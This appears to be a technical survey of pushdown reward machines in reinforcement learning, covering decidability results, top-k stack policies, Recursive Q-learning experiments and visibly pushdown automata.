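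Checking a machine against a finite rule, such as "no rewarded run breaks a decoration", reduces to another emptiness test. The auditor runs the pushdown machine alongside a finite automaton that detects violations, and tests whether any run both earns the reward and breaks the rule. The combination still has only one stack, so the same algorithm applies. *Input-Driven Double-Head Pushdown Automata* (2017) gives this argument for a related class of machines, and it works here too. If the regularity test shows that the stack is unnecessary, a finite reward machine can replace the specification, and all the guarantees for finite machines apply again.

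Equivalence was an open problem for about 30 years before Géraud Sénizergues proved it decidable (Fu and Yin, 2014, *Dividing Line between Decidable PDA's and Undecidable Ones*). He won the 2002 Gödel Prize for this. His proof was long, and *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars* (2010) is one of several attempts to simplify it. As with one-counter automata, the result also covers rewards. Decidability requires determinism, since equivalence is undecidable for pushdown automata that may choose between several moves.

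Inclusion is undecidable even for deterministic pushdown automata, as *Decision Problems for Deterministic Pushdown Automata on Infinite Words* (2014) recalls. This is because checking inclusion involves two stacks at once. A program's run can be written as a string that lists the contents of its memory after each step, with every second entry written backwards. One pushdown automaton can check the odd-numbered steps by pushing each entry onto its stack and comparing it with the next, while another checks the even-numbered steps. Both automata accept some common string exactly when the program halts, so no algorithm can tell in general whether two deterministic pushdown automata accept a string in common.

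Swapping "accept" and "reject" in a deterministic pushdown automaton gives another deterministic pushdown automaton. B accepts every string that A accepts if and only if A and the swapped version of B have no accepted string in common. An algorithm for inclusion could therefore decide whether two of these automata share an accepted string, which would solve the halting problem.

A designer who tightens a pushdown reward machine after finding a loophole would like to confirm that the new machine never rewards a run the old one rejected, but no general method can check this. The designer can avoid the problem by keeping the old machine and adding a finite automaton that blocks rewards for certain runs, because the combined machine can't reward anything new.

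### Policies that see the whole stack or only its top

The agent's policy also needs some access to the stack. Varricchione and colleagues define two kinds of policy. A full-stack policy chooses an action from the environment state, the control state and the entire stack. A top-k policy uses only the top k symbols of the stack, along with the two states. In the maze, a top-1 policy is enough, because the agent should take the shortest route to the treasure, and on the way back the top symbol determines the correct move.

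The table for a full-stack policy can grow exponentially with episode length, while the size of a top-k table depends only on k and the number of stack symbols. With four directions and a stack of up to 20 moves, a full-stack policy must distinguish about 1.5 trillion stack contents, but a top-1 policy must distinguish only five.

Optimal values exist even though the product is infinite, by the same contraction argument as for counters. Varricchione and colleagues group product states that share the same environment state, control state and top k stack symbols. Under their Proposition 1, if all the states in each group have the same optimal value and the same set of optimal actions, then the best top-k policy achieves the same values as the best full-stack policy.

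The condition is stricter than necessary, and the maze doesn't meet it. Suppose an agent is on its way back with γ = 0.9. Its value is 0.9³, or about 0.73, with four moves left on the stack, and 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, with ten. Both can happen in the same cell with the same top symbol, if the agent took a detour on the way there in one case but not the other. But the proof of the proposition uses only the actions, so it is enough for all the states in a group to share one optimal action, which a top-k policy can then choose throughout the group.

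Varricchione and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can't be checked on an infinite product. They suggest limiting the stack, for example to the greatest height it can reach in an episode, and checking the resulting finite product. This works in principle, but it requires the environment's transition probabilities and the optimal actions for every stack. Anyone who has computed those already has an optimal full-stack policy and doesn't need a top-k one. The check is probably most useful on a small version of a task, as evidence about a larger version.

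### When the top symbol is not enough

Varricchione and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that may leave the storeroom with the wrong supplies because it sees only the next room on its list. A small version of this case shows what happens to a learner.

Suppose the robot's stack holds two rooms. The kitchen is always on top, and below it is either the lab or the bathroom, each with probability 1/2. The robot already carries what it needs for the kitchen and has space for one more kit. In the first step, it picks up the lab kit or the bathroom kit. In the second step, it cleans the kitchen, which removes the top symbol and reveals the other room. If it has the right kit, it cleans that room in the third step. Otherwise, it first spends two extra steps swapping kits. It gets a reward of 1 when the stack is empty.

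With γ = 0.9, picking the right kit gives a return of 0.9² = 0.81 and picking the wrong one gives 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. A full-stack policy always picks the right kit. A top-1 policy sees only "kitchen" when it chooses, so whichever kit it picks is wrong half the time, and its average return is 0.733.

Q-learning with the top symbol converges in this task, but not to an optimal policy. The robot's actions don't affect the hidden room, so to the robot the second room seems to be chosen by a coin toss. The robot therefore sees an ordinary finite MDP, and Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies to it. The estimates for both kits settle at 0.733. More training doesn't help, and the learning curve looks like that of a learner that has found the best policy. The robot still completes every task, but more slowly than it would under an optimal policy.

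A top-2 policy solves this version, but it too fails when the list has another room on top. For every k, some task of this kind requires seeing more than k symbols. If the hidden symbols depend on the agent's earlier actions, what the agent sees may no longer be an MDP, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee that the agent will find even the best top-k policy.

Varricchione and colleagues tested the effect in a task called PaintWorld. The stack starts with one to five paint stains, and the agent requests between one and five units of soap at a time. A request for i units costs i/(i + 1), so a single request for exactly the right amount is best. They trained five agents, which saw one, two, three, four and five symbols respectively, for 500 episodes each. Agents that saw more symbols did better, and only the one that saw all five reached the optimum. The best strategy for an agent that sees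 one symbol is to request five units every time, at a cost of 0.83. If all five amounts of paint are equally common, the optimal average cost is 0.71.

### What agents learned in practice

When episodes have limited length, plain Q-learning on the full stack converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions, a guarantee that top-k learning lacks. But Varricchione and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, the full-stack agent had not learned the task by the end of training, while an agent that saw only the top symbol usually had.

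They also tried counterfactual updates, as Bester and colleagues did for counters. After each real step, the agent updates its estimates for every control state combined with every stack content that has come up so far. In the grid tasks they ran 10 test episodes at regular intervals during training, with these results:

| Task | Top symbol, plain Q-learning | Full stack, plain Q-learning | Full stack, counterfactual updates |
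|---|---|---|---|
| LetterEnv | learned | not learned in time | learned |
| Maze, 5 × 5 | learned | learned | unclear |
| Maze, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 | learned | not learned | ran out of computing time |
| Several treasures, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 | learned | not learned | not tested |
| DeliverWorld, trained and tested on 8 deliveries | learned | not learned | learned |
| DeliverWorld, trained on 4 and tested on 8 | not learned in time | not tested | not tested |

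In LetterEnv, where the agent must visit C as often as it visited A, the stack contains only one kind of symbol, so a full-stack policy has to learn each stack height separately. A top-1 policy depends only on whether any C's are left. The top-1 policy learned about as fast as a counting automaton with counterfactual updates. The pushdown agents with counterfactual updates learned even faster, whether they saw the whole stack or only its top.

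The size of the full-stack table causes the most trouble in the mazes, because every new route adds new stack contents. The top-1 agent solved all three maze sizes. The counterfactual agents had so many updates to make that they hit a limit on computing time in the larger mazes. A caption says they solved the 5 × 5 maze, but the paper's main text says they failed. In the version with several treasures, the agent first finds a safe location and then makes a round trip from there to each treasure. The route back to the start stays on the stack underneath the route to the current treasure. The top-1 agent learned this version too.

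DeliverWorld is a 20 × 20 grid in which the agent has to visit a sequence of location types, such as a shopping mall and then a clothing store. There may be several malls, and the best one can depend on where the agent has to go next, so seeing the top two stack symbols should help. With plain Q-learning, however, the top-2 agent failed to learn the eight-delivery task, and the full-stack agent stayed at the lowest possible score throughout. With a hierarchical method, which learns separate sub-policies for parts of the task, the top-2 agent learned faster than the top-1 agent. Varricchione and colleagues think this is because the top-2 agent could plan one delivery ahead.

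The counterfactual agents learned all the eight-delivery tasks fastest, even when they saw the full stack. A policy that sees the full stack can therefore work when there are few enough different stack contents to update them all.

When training episodes had four deliveries and tests had eight, the counterfactual and hierarchical agents that saw only the top one or two stack symbols learned to complete the longer task. The plain Q-learning agents were still improving when training ended. A full-stack agent would never have seen more than four orders on the stack during training, so its table entries for the first half of each test would still be initial guesses. A top-1 agent can use the same entries at any stack height.

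The last task, WaterWorld, has continuous movement instead of a grid. The agent touches eight balls numbered 2 to 9, and the machine pushes "even" or "odd" onto the stack for each. The agent must then empty the stack by touching ball 0 or ball 1, depending on the top symbol. Varricchione and colleagues compared three agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. One saw the machine's control state and top stack symbol. The other two had no access to the machine, but one had a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from earlier steps.

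On the 17 × 17 map, the agent with the machine learned the task quickly. The recurrent agent improved considerably, but its results still varied a lot at the end. On the 20 × 20 map, only the agent with the machine succeeded, consistently from the 20th training episode. This is good evidence that the machine's memory helps, but not that seeing one symbol is better than seeing the whole stack, because the experiment didn't include an agent that saw the whole stack. The task also doesn't need an unlimited stack. With four even and four odd balls, the stack has only 251 possible contents, so a finite reward machine with about 500 states could give the same rewards.

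## Why the best policy for a stack-based reward cannot be computed

A program can quickly check whether the pushdown reward machine of Varricchione and colleagues can ever give its reward. But even with full knowledge of a small finite environment, no algorithm can always find the policy most likely to earn that reward, or always estimate the best chance of success to within 0.49.

### Recursive MDPs

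Most results on this problem concern recursive MDPs, which Etessami and Yannakakis introduced in *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games* as models of programs with procedures. A recursive MDP consists of finitely many component MDPs that can call one another or themselves. Each component starts at an entry node and ends at an exit node. Each call goes onto a stack of pending calls and comes off when the called component reaches an exit. The caller then continues from a point that depends on which exit was reached, so the exit acts as a return value.

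Hahn, Perez and colleagues observe in *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that recursive MDPs can express any context-free requirement over a finite MDP, meaning any requirement a pushdown automaton can check. Their example is a robot that must reach a target without draining its battery. Charging by one unit calls a component and using one unit returns from it, so the number of pending calls equals the battery level.

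The same translation works for pushdown reward machines. Pushing a symbol becomes a call, and popping it becomes a return. Each exit has to record the environment state and the control state, because both carry over from before the pop. The office grid has 108 environment states, so a machine with four control states can need up to 108 × 4 = 432 exits per component.

### Writing a word and then flipping coins

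In the following game, the agent first writes a word. At each step it chooses the letter 0 or 1, and the reward machine pushes that letter onto its stack. After the agent chooses "stop" to end the word, the environment flips a fair coin at every step, whatever the agent does. The machine pops one letter per flip and uses the letter and the flip to determine its next control state. Once the stack is empty, the machine gives a reward of 1 if it is in an accepting control state and 0 otherwise. The environment needs only three states, one for writing and one for each side of the coin.

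For example, suppose the machine has two control states, 0 and 1, during the coin flips. It starts in 0 and accepts in 1. On heads it stays where it is, and on tails it moves to the state that matches the letter it just popped. It ends in state 1 with probability 3/4 if it pops two 1's, and 1/4 if it pops a 1 and then a 0. It accepts a word of n 1's with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the supremum is 1, but no policy attains it.

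After the agent stops writing, the machine and the coin together behave like a probabilistic finite automaton, which reads a word and picks each next state at random, with probabilities that depend on its current state and the letter it reads. The stack reverses the word, so the agent has to write it backwards.

An agent that always writes the same word succeeds with the probability that the automaton accepts that word. Choosing a word at random gives an average of these probabilities, which can't be higher than all of them, and an agent that never stops writing gets no reward. The best success probability is therefore the supremum of the acceptance probabilities over all words. Etessami and Yannakakis prove this equality for recursive MDPs.

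The agent can see the coin, the control state and the whole stack, but it makes all its choices before the first coin lands. The stack therefore makes a fully observable task as hard as planning without observations. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Related Stochastic Optimization Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) uses probabilistic automata to prove that such planning is undecidable.

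With only one letter, the agent could choose only the length of the word. The acceptance probabilities for lengths 1, 2, 3, … would satisfy a linear recurrence, and deciding whether any of them exceeds a threshold would be a case of the Positivity problem. That question is open for one counter, but the corresponding question with two letters is undecidable.

### Why no algorithm can find the best word

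*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs that no algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some word with probability above a given threshold. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda published the earliest in 1969. A 1989 proof by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton, which uses ideas of Rūsiņš Freivalds, starts from two-counter machines and also rules out approximation.

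In that proof, the word is supposed to be a record of a two-counter machine's run from start to halt, repeated many times. The record shows each counter value as a row of letters. An ordinary finite automaton can check almost everything else, such as the order of the control states, but it can't compare two arbitrarily long rows to check that their lengths are right. An automaton that flips coins can make this comparison with a small chance of error.

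One way to compare a row of i letters with a row of j letters uses two lotteries. At each repetition of the record, the automaton flips a coin to decide which one to run:

- In the "unequal" lottery, it picks one of the two rows at random and flips 20 coins for each letter in it.
- In the "equal" lottery, it flips 10 coins for each letter in both rows.

A lottery wins only if all its coins land heads, so the automaton needs to track only whether any coin has landed tails. If i = j, both lotteries flip 20i coins and are equally likely to win. If the lengths i and j differ by d, the "unequal" lottery is (2¹⁰ᵈ + 2⁻¹⁰ᵈ)/2 times as likely to win, a factor of at least 512.

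To check a whole record, the automaton runs the same lottery on every pair of rows it has to compare, and counts a win only if every coin for every pair lands heads. A single wrong row still makes an "unequal" win at least 512 times as likely as an "equal" one. The automaton rejects if ten "unequal" wins occur before the first "equal" win, and accepts if an "equal" win comes sooner. It rejects a correct record once in 1,024 decisions and accepts a faulty one at most 2% of the time. If the word ends before a decision, it rejects.

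If the two-counter machine halts, the agent can write its record often enough for the automaton to accept with probability about 99.9%. If the machine never halts, every record contains a mistake, and the automaton accepts no word with probability above 2%. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would solve the halting problem.

Using more coins makes both errors arbitrarily small. Etessami and Yannakakis conclude that no algorithm can approximate the best success probability to within any fixed error below 1/2. An error of 1/2 is trivial to achieve by always answering 1/2. As with one counter, a planner can keep improving its lower bound, here by trying longer words, but it can't compute how close the bound is to the supremum.

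Rote shows that the threshold question is undecidable even for automata with two letters and fair coin flips, whatever the threshold. He also constructs a fixed automaton with 11 states for which the question is undecidable even when only the probabilities of its starting states vary. In the writing game, the environment could randomly pick the starting state when the agent stops. So there is a single pushdown reward machine for which no algorithm can answer the threshold question, even if the environments differ only in the probabilities of that choice.

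It is also undecidable whether the agent can succeed with probability 1. Etessami and Yannakakis prove this by, in effect, having the agent repeat the writing game until it has won more games than it has lost. If the agent can win each game with probability 0.9, it succeeds with probability 1. If it can win each game with probability at most 0.1, it succeeds with probability at most 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. With one counter, however, an exponential-time algorithm can decide whether success with probability 1 is possible.

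Some questions about whether a probability is 0 or 1 remain decidable. The emptiness test still shows whether any policy has a chance above 0 of earning the reward. It is also decidable whether some policy can avoid a penalty with certainty, but this problem is EXPTIME-complete.

### Runs that have to end

The writing game sets no limit on how long the agent can write. Hahn and colleagues restrict their theory to "proper" recursive MDPs, in which every policy ends the run within a finite expected number of steps. Their Theorem 1 states that the threshold question is undecidable even with this restriction.

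The proof of this theorem has a gap. In the proof, each letter has a fixed chance of ending the run in failure, and the question is whether the agent can succeed with probability 1/2. But if that chance is 0.1, a word of seven or more letters succeeds with probability at most 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A program could therefore answer the question by checking all words of up to six letters.

A construction by Etessami and Yannakakis closes the gap. Before each choice the agent makes, the run ends with probability 1/2, and when this happens the agent gets a reward of 1/2 on average. If the automaton accepts a word of n letters with probability P, the value of writing that word is

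1/2 + (P − 1/2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹.

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when P does, so the threshold question is still undecidable. But the best value is now easy to approximate, because long words hardly affect it. A program can find it to within 0.001 by checking only the 255 words of up to seven letters.

Discounting has the same effect. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reward machine gives 0.05 at every step until the stack is empty, then a final reward of 1 or 0. Receiving 0.05 forever is worth 0.5. A word that gets its final reward after T steps is worth 0.5 + 0.9ᵀ(P − 0.5), which again exceeds 0.5 exactly when P does. The threshold question is therefore undecidable for discounted pushdown reward machines, although a planner can approximate the optimal value by looking 66 steps ahead.

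Theorem 2 of Hahn and colleagues covers undiscounted rewards. It states that the optimal value is PAC-learnable under these assumptions:

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Every policy ends the run within a finite expected number of steps. | An agent that can write, charge or wander forever |
| A common limit on that number still holds if the transition probabilities change by a small amount. | Runs that end only through an event too rare for the agent to measure |
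| The expected stack height at step k is at most c₀ − μ × (the expected number of steps the run has lasted so far). | Policies that build ever taller stacks on average |
| Every policy's expected total reward is between −b and b, even after small changes in the probabilities. | Unlimited expected gains or losses |

The learner must know c₀, μ and b. The assumption about stack height also limits runs to an average of at most c₀/μ steps under any policy, because a stack can't have a negative height. Hahn and colleagues show that a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to c₀ = 11 and μ = 0.1, which gives a limit of 110 steps.

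The learner estimates the transition probabilities, unrolls the recursive MDP to a fixed depth, and solves the resulting finite MDP. The proof uses a depth of c₀b/(με′) for a final error of 4ε′. With b = 10 and a final error of 0.01, the depth is 440,000 steps. The theorem shows that learning is possible but doesn't provide a practical method.

The original writing game violates these assumptions because the agent can write forever, and even among policies that eventually stop, there is no limit on the expected length of a run. The undecidability proof depends on this. In the lottery with 20 coins per letter, comparing two rows of three letters takes about 10¹⁸ attempts per win, so the agent has to write the record at least that many times. If the run ended with probability 1/2 at each letter, a word that long would change the value by far too little for any practical approximation to detect,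 but the change would still decide the threshold question.

### Checking a policy that is already fixed

We can compute how well a given policy does if it has finite memory. If the policy doesn't depend on the stack, the policy and the environment together form a finite Markov chain. *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems Against Pushdown Specifications* (Dubslaff, Baier and Berg, 2012) proves that it is decidable whether such a chain satisfies a deterministic pushdown specification with at least a given probability. The proof combines the chain and the specification into a probabilistic pushdown automaton, for which *Model Checking Probabilistic Pushdown Automata* had already proved similar questions decidable. A policy that depends on only the top k stack symbols also yields such an automaton.

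The calculation extends the emptiness test. For a fixed policy, each triple (u, z, v) has a probability, which is the chance that a machine in state u with z on top of its stack eventually removes z and ends in v. These probabilities satisfy a system of polynomial equations. For example, suppose a robot finishes the job on top of its stack with probability 1/4 and otherwise replaces it with two new jobs. The probability x of ever clearing the original job satisfies

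x = 1/4 + (3/4)x²,

because the robot either finishes at once or has to clear two jobs. The solutions are 1/3 and 1, and the smaller one is correct. In larger systems the correct solution may be irrational, but an algorithm can still compare it with a threshold.

This method fails when the agent still has to choose its actions. Each triple gives the probability of leaving in one particular state v, and an action that makes one such state more likely may make another less likely. The best choice depends on the stack's deeper contents, which can take infinitely many forms. A designer can check any finite list of finite-memory policies and pick the best, but has no general way to know how much better an unlisted policy might be.

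### Replacing the stack with the values of the exits

The lower part of the stack affects the agent's choice only through the rewards the agent can expect after each exit. *Recursive Q-learning*, the algorithm of Hahn and colleagues, therefore replaces the stack with a list v of these expected rewards, one for each exit of the current component. If two stacks give the same exit values, the same actions are best for both, even if the stacks' contents differ.

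The cleaning robot, for example, has to choose a kit for the next room before it cleans the kitchen. Leaving the kitchen with the lab kit and leaving it with the bathroom kit are two different exits. With γ = 0.9, the exit with the right kit for the next room has value 1, and the other has value 0.81. The robot needs only these two values to choose correctly, even if the list contains hundreds of rooms.

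For a node q in the current component, the optimal value x(v, q) follows these rules:

- At an exit, it is that exit's entry in v.
- At a call, it is x(v′, entry), where v′ lists the values, under v, of the points where the caller may continue.
- Everywhere else, it is the maximum over actions of r + Σ p(q′ | q, a) x(v, q′).

Hahn and colleagues prove that for proper recursive MDPs, a policy that is optimal under these equations is also optimal in the original problem with the full stack. During learning, the agent calculates v′ from its current estimates whenever it makes a call, and goes back to the old v when the call ends. It then subtracts the smallest exit value in v′ from every exit value, because shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change the best action.

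The list v can take infinitely many values, so the agent has to round them or use a neural network instead of a table. The list is also long in a large environment, with up to 432 numbers in the office grid. The exit values are estimates that change as the agent learns. Hahn and colleagues don't guarantee convergence in general, but they prove it for two classes of proper recursive MDPs.

One class allows several exits but no randomness in the environment. With a step size of 1, the estimates converge if the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often. A run in such an MDP can't return to an earlier configuration, because it could then repeat the loop forever. Correct values therefore spread backwards from the ends of runs. The writing game doesn't belong to this class because of its coins.

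The other class allows randomness but only one exit per component, so the value of a call is the value of the subtask plus the value of what follows. The agent can maximise each separately without looking at the stack, and Q-learning converges under the usual conditions on step sizes. If the learner knows an upper bound on the expected length of a run, it can also learn the optimal value efficiently in the PAC sense. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that the agent also doesn't need the stack to maximise the probability that a run ends in a single-exit MDP. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Branching Markov Decision Processes and Probabilistic Min(Max) Polynomial Bellman Equations* (2012) shows how to approximate this maximum probability in polynomial time.

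A pushdown reward machine leads to single-exit components only if every pop of a given symbol happens in the same environment state and leaves the machine in the same control state. This would hold if the robot had to return to its charging station before crossing any job off its list. A policy that sees only the top symbol would then be optimal for the total reward, and the designer could know this without calculating any values. Ordinary discounting removes this guarantee, because delaying the current job also delays the rewards further down the stack. Hahn and colleagues model this discounting by adding an extra exit.

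The experiments tested the algorithm on three tasks, with ten runs for each method. The baseline agents used ordinary Q-learning or a deep Q-network, and treated calls and returns like any other move.

In the cloud-computing task, the agent can run a job whole at a cost of 8 or split it into three parts. Splitting the job and combining the results cost 0.5 each. For each part, the agent chooses between a fast server, which costs 1 but crashes with probability 0.4 and then has to start again, and a reliable one, which costs 1.5 but can be interrupted. An interruption brings compensation of 0.2 and a small delay. A part costs about 1.67 on average on the fast server and 1.4475 on the reliable one, so the best policy splits the job and uses the reliable server, for a total cost of 5.3425. Recursive Q-learning, with exit values rounded to the nearest 0.001, quickly found this policy, while ordinary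 Q-learning kept fluctuating around a worse one.

The second task takes place in an infinitely deep cave with two alternating types of level. The agent needs climbing equipment to get out, and the short route to the equipment crosses traps that drop the agent to the next level with probability 0.5. The best policy takes this route even though the agent may fall any number of times. Recursive Q-learning converged to this policy, as expected from the theorem for single-exit MDPs, while ordinary Q-learning didn't improve.

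The third task uses a stack to check the agent's behaviour. On a 3 × 3 grid, the agent must reach the centre with a sequence of moves that is a palindrome of even length. From the middle of the left edge, for example, it can go west into the wall, then east, east and west. The agent marks the middle and the end of the palindrome with a special action. To make sure that runs end, the environment replaces each chosen move with this action with probability 0.01. The task combines randomness with several exits, so neither convergence theorem covers it. Recursive Q-learning with a neural network still learned an optimal policy, but the deep Q-network did not find a good one.

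## Visibly pushdown automata keep analysis decidable but not optimisation

A designer who tightens a pushdown reward machine can't check in general that the new version rewards only runs the old one rewarded. The two machines may push and pop at different times, so a program that runs both needs two stacks, and two stacks are enough to simulate any program. Alur and Madhusudan (2005), in *Visibly Pushdown Languages*, avoid this by giving each event a fixed type that determines the stack operation. A call makes the automaton push exactly one symbol, a return makes it pop one, and a local event changes only the control state. The automaton still chooses which symbol to push, and its next state can depend on the symbol it pops. If a return occurs on an empty stack, the automaton reads the bottom marker and leaves it in place.

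Such an automaton is called visibly pushdown because the events alone determine when the stack grows and shrinks. Kurt Mehlhorn studied the same class in the 1980s under the name "input-driven" languages, according to the survey *Complexity of Input-Driven Pushdown Automata*. The survey also describes an algorithm that checks a recorded run in logarithmic memory, so scoring a run with a million calls doesn't require storing a million symbols.

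### Two specifications on one stack

Suppose a laboratory robot handles boxes that may contain other boxes. The events "open plain" and "open fragile" are calls, "close" is a return, and "run" and "done" are local. The specification gives a reward of 1 at "done" if every box is closed. It needs two control states, "all closed" and "some open". At each opening it pushes its current state and moves to "some open", and at each "close" it goes back to the state it pops.

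A safety rule forbids the robot to run while a fragile box is open, even if the robot is working on a plain box inside it. No finite automaton can check this rule at every nesting depth, because it would have to match each "close" to its box. A visibly pushdown automaton can check it with the states "safe", "fragile open" and "violated". It pushes its state onto the stack at each opening and restores that state at the matching "close", except that it never leaves "violated".

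Both automata push at every opening and pop at every "close", so their stacks always have the same height and a single stack of pairs can replace them. After "open plain" and "open fragile", that stack holds (some open, safe) on top of (all closed, safe). The combined automaton has 2 × 3 = 6 control states, each a pair of the original states, and its stack symbols are the same six pairs. The emptiness algorithm for pushdown machines therefore has at most 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 triples to find.

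The algorithm reports that the combination can reach "all closed, violated", for example through "open fragile, run, close". The specification would then give the reward at "done" for a forbidden run. If the designer withholds the reward after a violation and repeats the test, a negative answer holds for every run, however deeply the boxes are nested.

Running two automata side by side accepts the intersection of their languages. For deterministic automata, an auditor can therefore decide inclusion by combining the new specification with the complement of the old one, which swaps "accept" and "reject", and testing for emptiness. To compare rewards, the auditor can run both reward machines on the shared stack and look for a reachable combination from which the next event earns different amounts. The costs are:

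| Question | Deterministic pushdown | Deterministic visibly pushdown | Nondeterministic visibly pushdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptiness | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Equivalence | decidable, with enormous known bounds | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Inclusion | undecidable | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |

A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves, and it accepts a run if at least one sequence of moves ends in acceptance. Reward machines are deterministic, but a safety rule may be much shorter in nondeterministic form. Alur and Madhusudan show how to make any visibly pushdown automaton deterministic, which isn't always possible for ordinary pushdown automata. If the original has n states, the deterministic version can have about 2 to the power n², or more than 33 million for n = 5.

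An auditor can often avoid this exponential blow-up. If the rule describes the forbidden runs, the auditor only has to intersect it with the specification, which takes polynomial time even for nondeterministic automata. The blow-up arises when the rule describes the permitted runs, because the auditor must then complement it. *A Tighter Bound for the Determinization of Visibly Pushdown Automata* (2009) reports that the first software library for these automata generated even unreachable states and easily got stuck on small examples, whereas the paper's own implementation generates only reachable states.

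All of this requires the specifications to agree on the type of every event. *Visibly Linear Dynamic Logic* (2015) defines a temporal logic whose formulas can contain visibly pushdown languages, and an algorithm can decide whether any run satisfies a given formula. Without that agreement, when formulas may contain arbitrary deterministic pushdown languages, the question becomes undecidable, because a formula can then express that two deterministic pushdown automata accept a common string.

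### Which tasks fit

A visibly pushdown automaton can recognise the task "N A's, one B, then N C's" if A is a call, B is local and C is a return. The automaton pushes a special symbol for the first A and an ordinary one for each later A. When a C removes the special symbol, the counts match and the automaton gives the reward. The reward comes at the last C, one event earlier than with the counting automaton of Bester and colleagues.

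With the same event types, the automaton can't check "N C's, one B, then N A's", because the C's arrive when the stack is empty and leave nothing on it. Swapping the types of A and C would let it check this order but not the original one. No assignment of types therefore works for a specification that rewards both orders.

In the maze task of Varricchione and colleagues, "right" has to push while the agent is searching for the treasure and pop while it is returning, but one event can't be both a call and a return. The task fits if the labelling function also outputs the phase, so that "right while searching" is a call and "right while returning" is a return. The environment then has to store one more bit, which doubles the number of states for a 25-cell maze from 25 to 50. The same change works for the palindrome task on which Hahn and colleagues tested Recursive Q-learning, since the agent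 already marks the middle of the palindrome with a special action.

Alur and Madhusudan prove that every context-free language can be relabelled this way, giving a visibly pushdown language whose strings also record whether each symbol pushes, pops or leaves the stack alone. In the maze, one bit is enough, but in other tasks, producing the labels may require running the original pushdown automaton. Two specifications may also need different labels for the same run, so relabelling doesn't make inclusion decidable for pushdown machines in general.

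As Alur and Madhusudan point out, no assignment of letters to calls and returns lets a visibly pushdown automaton recognise "as many A's as B's, in any order". Suppose A is a call and B is a return. If a run starts with B's, the stack stays empty, so an automaton with k control states must reach the same state after two different numbers of B's among the first k + 1. It then can't require a different number of A's in each case. Swapping the types causes the same failure for runs that start with A's. Under any other assignment, the automaton either never pushes or never pops, so the stack doesn't help. A one-counter automaton can recognise the language by storing the difference in its counter and recording which letter is ahead in its control state.

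### The best policy is still uncomputable

Visibility makes inclusion decidable, but it does not make the best policy computable. The writing game used to prove undecidability for pushdown reward machines is already visible, because each event determines the stack operation. In this game, the agent writes a word of 0's and 1's, and coin flips then remove the letters one at a time. The events "0" and "1" always push, "heads" and "tails" always pop, and "stop" leaves the stack unchanged. After the last letter is gone, the next flip reads the bottom marker, and the machine gives its reward if it is in an accepting state.

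The reward machine in this game is therefore already visibly pushdown. Although the environment is finite and the agent can see everything, no algorithm can estimate the best success probability to within any fixed error below 1/2. This is an inference from the form of the existing proof, not a theorem quoted from the literature. The original argument carries over because neither the game nor the machine has to change.

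The discounted version uses the same events, so its threshold question is also undecidable. Restricting the agent to finite memory doesn't make the question decidable. An agent needs only finite memory to write a fixed word, and *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) notes that the threshold question for probabilistic automata stays undecidable under this restriction.

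The proof needs a small change for success with probability 1. In the original version, the agent repeats the writing game until it has won more games than it has lost, and the stack stores the surplus of losses underneath the current word. The machine would have to push after a loss and pop after a win, but the last coin flip can be the same event in both cases, and in a visibly pushdown automaton the event alone determines whether the machine pushes or pops.

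The agent can instead announce the result of each game. "Lost" is a call, "won" is a return, and a false announcement ends the run without a reward. The agent sees the control state, so it can always announce the correct result and then start a new word. It gets the reward if it announces a win when no losses are left on the stack. This change makes the goal visibly pushdown, but whether the agent can succeed with probability 1 remains undecidable.

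The visibly pushdown restriction also doesn't remove the weakness of policies that depend only on the top of the stack. For the cleaning robot with a hidden second room, adding a room to the list can be a call and finishing a room can be a return, but the robot still has to choose its supplies before it can see which room comes next.

### Opponents are easier than coins

The agent's problem becomes decidable when the environment has no randomness. In a deterministic environment, finding a successful policy is the emptiness problem. If an opponent makes the environment's choices, the task is a pushdown game. Walukiewicz's *Pushdown processes* gives an exponential-time procedure for finding the winner and proves that a pushdown automaton can carry out the winning strategy. The theorem doesn't require visibility, because a finite environment and a pushdown reward machine together have only one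 stack.

In the writing game, an opponent who picks the sides of the coin is easier to analyse than a random toss, because all that matters about a stack is the set of control states from which the agent is certain to win. With two control states, there are only four such sets. The earlier two-state machine accepts in state 1, and on tails it moves to the state matching the popped letter. For the empty stack, the set is {1}. Adding a 1 to the stack leaves the set unchanged, and adding a 0 makes it empty, after which no further letter can help. The machine starts in state 0, which is never in the set, so the agent can't guarantee a win.

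With a fair coin, the planner needs the probability of winning from each control state. From state 0, a stack of n 1's gives a probability of 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is different for every n, so a finite list of sets can't replace these probabilities. Solving the game also shows only whether the agent can guarantee success, while a designer may care about how likely success is. The agent can't guarantee success against an opponent, but writing ten 1's succeeds 99.9% of the time with a fair coin.

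Visibility matters in games when the environment has its own stack, as a program with recursive procedures does. Pushdown games with pushdown goals are undecidable because they involve two stacks. In *Visibly Pushdown Games*, Löding, Madhusudan and Serre prove that the problem is decidable if the environment and the goal push and pop together. It is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time is doubly exponential. *Visibly Pushdown Modular Games* (2014) shows that the problem is also undecidable for pushdown goals and decidable for visibly pushdown ones when strategies are modular, meaning that the choices inside a procedure can't depend on where the program called it from.

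### Chance without choices

Visibility also helps in a probabilistic environment with a stack, as long as the agent has no choices left to make. Dubslaff and colleagues prove that an algorithm can check such an environment against a pushdown specification if their stack moves match, but that relaxing this condition slightly makes the problem undecidable.

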